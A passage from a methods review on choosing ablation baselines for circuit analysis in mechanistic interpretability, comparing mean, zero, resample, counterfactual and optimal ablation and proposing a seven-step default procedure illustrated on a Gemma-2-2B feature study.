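MIB uses mean and optimal ablation only to find circuits. On its measure of distance from the full model, optimal ablation did about as well as mean ablation. The table gives two other measures. The first three rows show how much of the network's behaviour the circuits recover, averaged over a range of circuit sizes. Higher scores are better and can exceed 1. The last row, from a small network trained to contain a known circuit, gives the probability that a method ranks a connection in that circuit above one outside it.

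| Test | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Name completion, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Known circuit | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Optimal ablation clearly beat mean ablation in one test and roughly tied with it in three. Counterfactual ablation came last on the known circuit, the only test that doesn't use counterfactual ablation for scoring. The gap is small and comes from one network, but it suggests that some of counterfactual ablation's success in the other tests comes from using the same method to find circuits and to score them.

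In MIB, Mueller and colleagues tested a slightly different version of Li and Janson's method, fitting the constants to the correct answers instead of the intact network's predictions. They have no optimal-ablation scores for the two larger models because they left out any method that took more than a week.

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I5 — Confound Control*, part of a website that sets out criteria for claims about circuits, has a more direct rule, which is to always run zero and resample ablation alongside mean ablation. Mean ablation sends average content to every later layer, and the damage it does could come from disrupting those layers. Under the criterion, comparable damage from all three ablations rules out this explanation. A study that uses only one type of ablation gets a "partial pass".

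It helps to run several rules, but agreement among these three is weak evidence. On GPT-2 small, Li and Janson found similar average gaps under all three, each more than eleven times the gap under optimal ablation. All three can therefore give similar results while mostly measuring spoofing.

Other proposals concern reporting. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want papers that make causal claims to list their assumptions, test at least one and explain what would change if it failed. They found that none of 10 papers had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for a sample of 30, but its coders saw only abstracts and basic details, so they were unlikely to find such a section in the main text. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes that researchers register a prediction before they generate the test data.

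*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods prevented a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues recommend null baselines and several sets of prompts, among other checks.

### Seven steps

The default procedure below combines these proposals with the experimental evidence. No source recommends the whole sequence, and nobody has tested whether following it leads to more reliable conclusions.

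| Step | Source or inference |
|---|---|
| 1. State the question, then choose the baseline that answers it. | Miller and colleagues; Mueller and colleagues |
| 2. Use matched counterfactuals where pairs exist. Otherwise resample from many donors and report the spread. | Zhang and Nanda for matched pairs; the rest is inferred |
| 3. Report mean ablation too, with the content and size of the reference set. Add optimal ablation as a lower bound if affordable. | Mechanistic Validity for comparing rules; the details are inferred |
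| 4. Use zero ablation alone only for questions about removal. | Inferred from the register and pruning studies |
| 5. Run everything on the same prompts and model version. | Inferred from medicine and the MambaVision study |
| 6. Add matched nulls, a positive control, a graded metric and held-out prompts. | Huang; Reblitz-Richardson for the positive control |
| 7. Fix the main baseline in advance, and claim only what survives the others. | Bugaud for advance commitment; the limit on claims is inferred |

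Step 1 comes first because a component can matter for one question and not for another. Testing whether a component carries a particular detail requires a donor that differs in that detail. A total ablation is the right choice for measuring how well the network could perform without the component's information.

Matched counterfactuals are the default main baseline because the researcher knows what the replacement changes. If no suitable pairs exist, the default is resampling, which tests many values that the component really produces. Mechanistic Validity's *A04 — Woodward Interventionism* favors resampling for a similar reason, since a causal relationship should hold over a range of interventions. Choosing resampling over means is a close call, because resampling can insert conflicting information.

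Reporting the spread of effects across donors helps to reveal when a few donors account for the average. Suppose that resampling from 20 donors lowers the logit difference by an average of 2 for each of two components. For the first component, every donor lowers it by about 2. For the second, two donors lower it by 20 each and the other 18 have no effect. The second component's score depends entirely on those two donors, which the researcher should inspect.

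Mean ablation belongs beside the main result because it adds little information about any particular prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) illustrates why researchers should describe the reference set in detail. It searched for circuits in a small Llama model on a task that required completing a year with a later one. Switching from means to counterfactual values left the circuit's error rate at about 20%, but the two circuits shared only 57% of the connections found in either. On a grammar task, the overlap was 96%. When the mean on the year task was computed separately for each token position instead of across positions, the resulting circuit had only 30% overlap with the original mean-ablation circuit, and the error rate rose to 41%.

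Optimal ablation is a lower bound only for total ablations, and an imperfect fit will overstate the minimum. Because optimal ablation makes circuits look better than they are in sufficiency tests, a researcher should fit the constants on one set of prompts and report the score on another.

Step 4 still leaves room for zero ablation as an extra check beside the mean.

### Keeping the comparison fair

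Step 5 applies the idea of a concurrent control to everything that can differ between two measurements, including token position. Researchers usually ablate a sparse autoencoder feature at the token where it is most active, but that token depends on the autoencoder. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting point. On average, the most active token was the same in two of them for only 13.9% of features.

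Disagreement about particular features accounted for 7.6% of the variance in measured effects when each autoencoder used its own tokens, and a share indistinguishable from zero when the tokens were shared. In a smaller Gemma model, the share fell from 11.9% to between 2.4% and 6.3%, depending on how Noël chose the shared tokens. Of five published papers that Noël checked, four didn't report the token position and one used a single hand-picked token.

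*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* shows that much of step 6 is practical. It identifies circuits using 1,000 prompts per task and measures accuracy on 200 others. Its matched random controls exclude the circuit's components. Liu and colleagues describe using random sets of equal size as common practice and average over ten of them, but they let those sets include the target components. That can make the random ablations look more damaging and the real effect less unusual.

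Ablating the same number of components doesn't ensure a disturbance of the same size. Noël compared rarely active features with similar features from a random dictionary. The rarely active features had 0.68 times the effect of the random ones in raw terms, but 1.69 times the effect per unit of disturbance, which reversed the conclusion. Researchers should report both figures or use a baseline matched for the size of the disturbance.

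Step 7 prevents researchers from choosing a baseline after seeing which one gives the best result. In its draft guidance on Bayesian methods, the FDA asks for similar commitments before investigators search for old data to borrow. Noël's results also show why claims need testing on new data, since every explanation that had held up on 96 text sequences failed on 384. In an earlier draft, Noël had concluded that causal importance wasn't a property of the feature, but withdrew that conclusion after controlling for token position.

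### The steps applied to the Gemma feature

*Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* dropped the claim that head 3 drives a repetition feature in Gemma-2-2B when mean ablation didn't reproduce the zero-ablation result.

| Step | What the researcher did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | Asked which head drives the feature, but decided only later that this meant the head's variation around its mean | Partly met |
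| 2. Counterfactual or resample | Neither | Never run |
| 3. Mean and optimal | Ran mean ablation on 2,000 described sequences, but not optimal ablation | Partly met |
| 4. Zero only for removal | Based the first draft on zeros alone | Failed, then corrected |
| 5. Same prompts and model | Used the same sequences and model for both rules | Met |
| 6. Controls | Used a graded measure and compared heads in the same layer, but reported no held-out test of the head | Partly met |
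| 7. Advance choice and limited claim | Didn't fix the baseline in advance, but dropped the claim when the rules disagreed | Half met |

The study also contains a useful but unplanned positive control. Both rules agreed about head 6's effect on another feature, so mean ablation could detect such an effect in this setup. Ablating the 50 features most associated with repetition lowered the model's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for the random null, which ablated 50 random features. That supports a claim about the repetition-associated features as a group, but not one about head 3.

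The researcher trained the autoencoder three times and found a similar repetition feature each time. The figures from the two extra versions measure how 50 features together affect accuracy, so they don't show whether the result for head 3 would recur.

The most useful missing experiment is the counterfactual one in step 2. The researcher could replace the first occurrence of the repeated word with another word that has the same number of tokens, then insert head 3's output from the altered sequence into the original run. If the feature's activity falls, the head carries information about the repetition. If the activity falls only when the head is zeroed, the head probably supplies a constant.

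The effect of resample ablation need not fall between those of zero and mean ablation, although the researcher expected it to. If the feature responds linearly to the head's output, resampling from the same sequences used for mean ablation gives the same average change and only adds spread around it.

For now, the evidence supports only a narrower claim: zeroing head 3 reduces the feature's activity on these artificial sequences.

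### Objections to a default

The default procedure takes more compute than a single ablation. Suppose a researcher tests one circuit on 200 matched pairs, computes means from 1,000 reference prompts, and ablates 20 random sets using both counterfactual and mean ablation. This takes 200 intact runs, 200 donor runs, 400 ablated runs, 1,000 reference runs and 8,000 null runs, for a total of 9,800. With short prompts and a small model, one graphics card can do this in minutes.

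Running the default procedure at every stage of a search through thousands of connections would take too much compute. Researchers can search with a faster approximation and apply the default to the circuit they intend to publish. For very large models, they could use fewer null sets and leave out optimal ablation. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the entire search on at least 100 resampled datasets, which takes more compute than the default. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 0.8. Their own circuits averaged 0.56.

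Another objection is that different baselines answer different questions, so disagreement between them needn't count against a claim. This is correct, and step 7 shouldn't require every rule to give the same number. A disagreement often points to a more precise claim:

| Pattern of damage | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Zero large, mean small | The network relies on the component's average output more than on its variation. |
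| Mean large, optimal small | The network can do well with a fixed value, but the mean is a poor choice. |
| Counterfactual large, mean small | The component can push the network towards another answer, but the network can mostly do without its information. |
| Counterfactual small, mean large | The component may carry information that the matched prompts share. |

These are starting points, because self-repair or a poor reference set could produce some of the same patterns. A result counts against the original claim only if the baseline tests that claim.

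More baselines also give researchers more chances to find a result they like. Suppose five baselines each have a 5% chance of making an irrelevant component look important. If their errors are independent, a researcher who reports any positive result has a 23% chance of a false finding. Requiring all five to agree keeps that chance at or below 5%, but it also rejects many real effects. If each baseline independently detects a real effect 80% of the time, all five will detect it only 33% of the time. Committing to one main baseline avoids both problems, as long as the researcher reports the others in full and uses them to narrow the claim.

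Lan and colleagues worry that standards could turn into box-ticking, as do Lin and Liu. A study could follow all seven steps and still use a badly chosen donor. Publishing the prompts, replacement values and code would at least let other researchers find the mistake.

The most basic objection to a default procedure is Miller and colleagues' finding that the ablation partly determines the task. If so, no single replacement rule can be right for every study. But researchers can still agree on how to choose a rule, just as medicine's guideline helps investigators choose among five types of control group without prescribing one for every trial.

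In their example, a network tracks token positions and uses them to calculate a proportion. If the question is how it uses the positions, the default donor keeps them and leaves the mechanism that supplies them outside the circuit. If the question includes that mechanism, the researcher needs a replacement that removes position information. A mean across all positions would remove it but keep the component's constant output.
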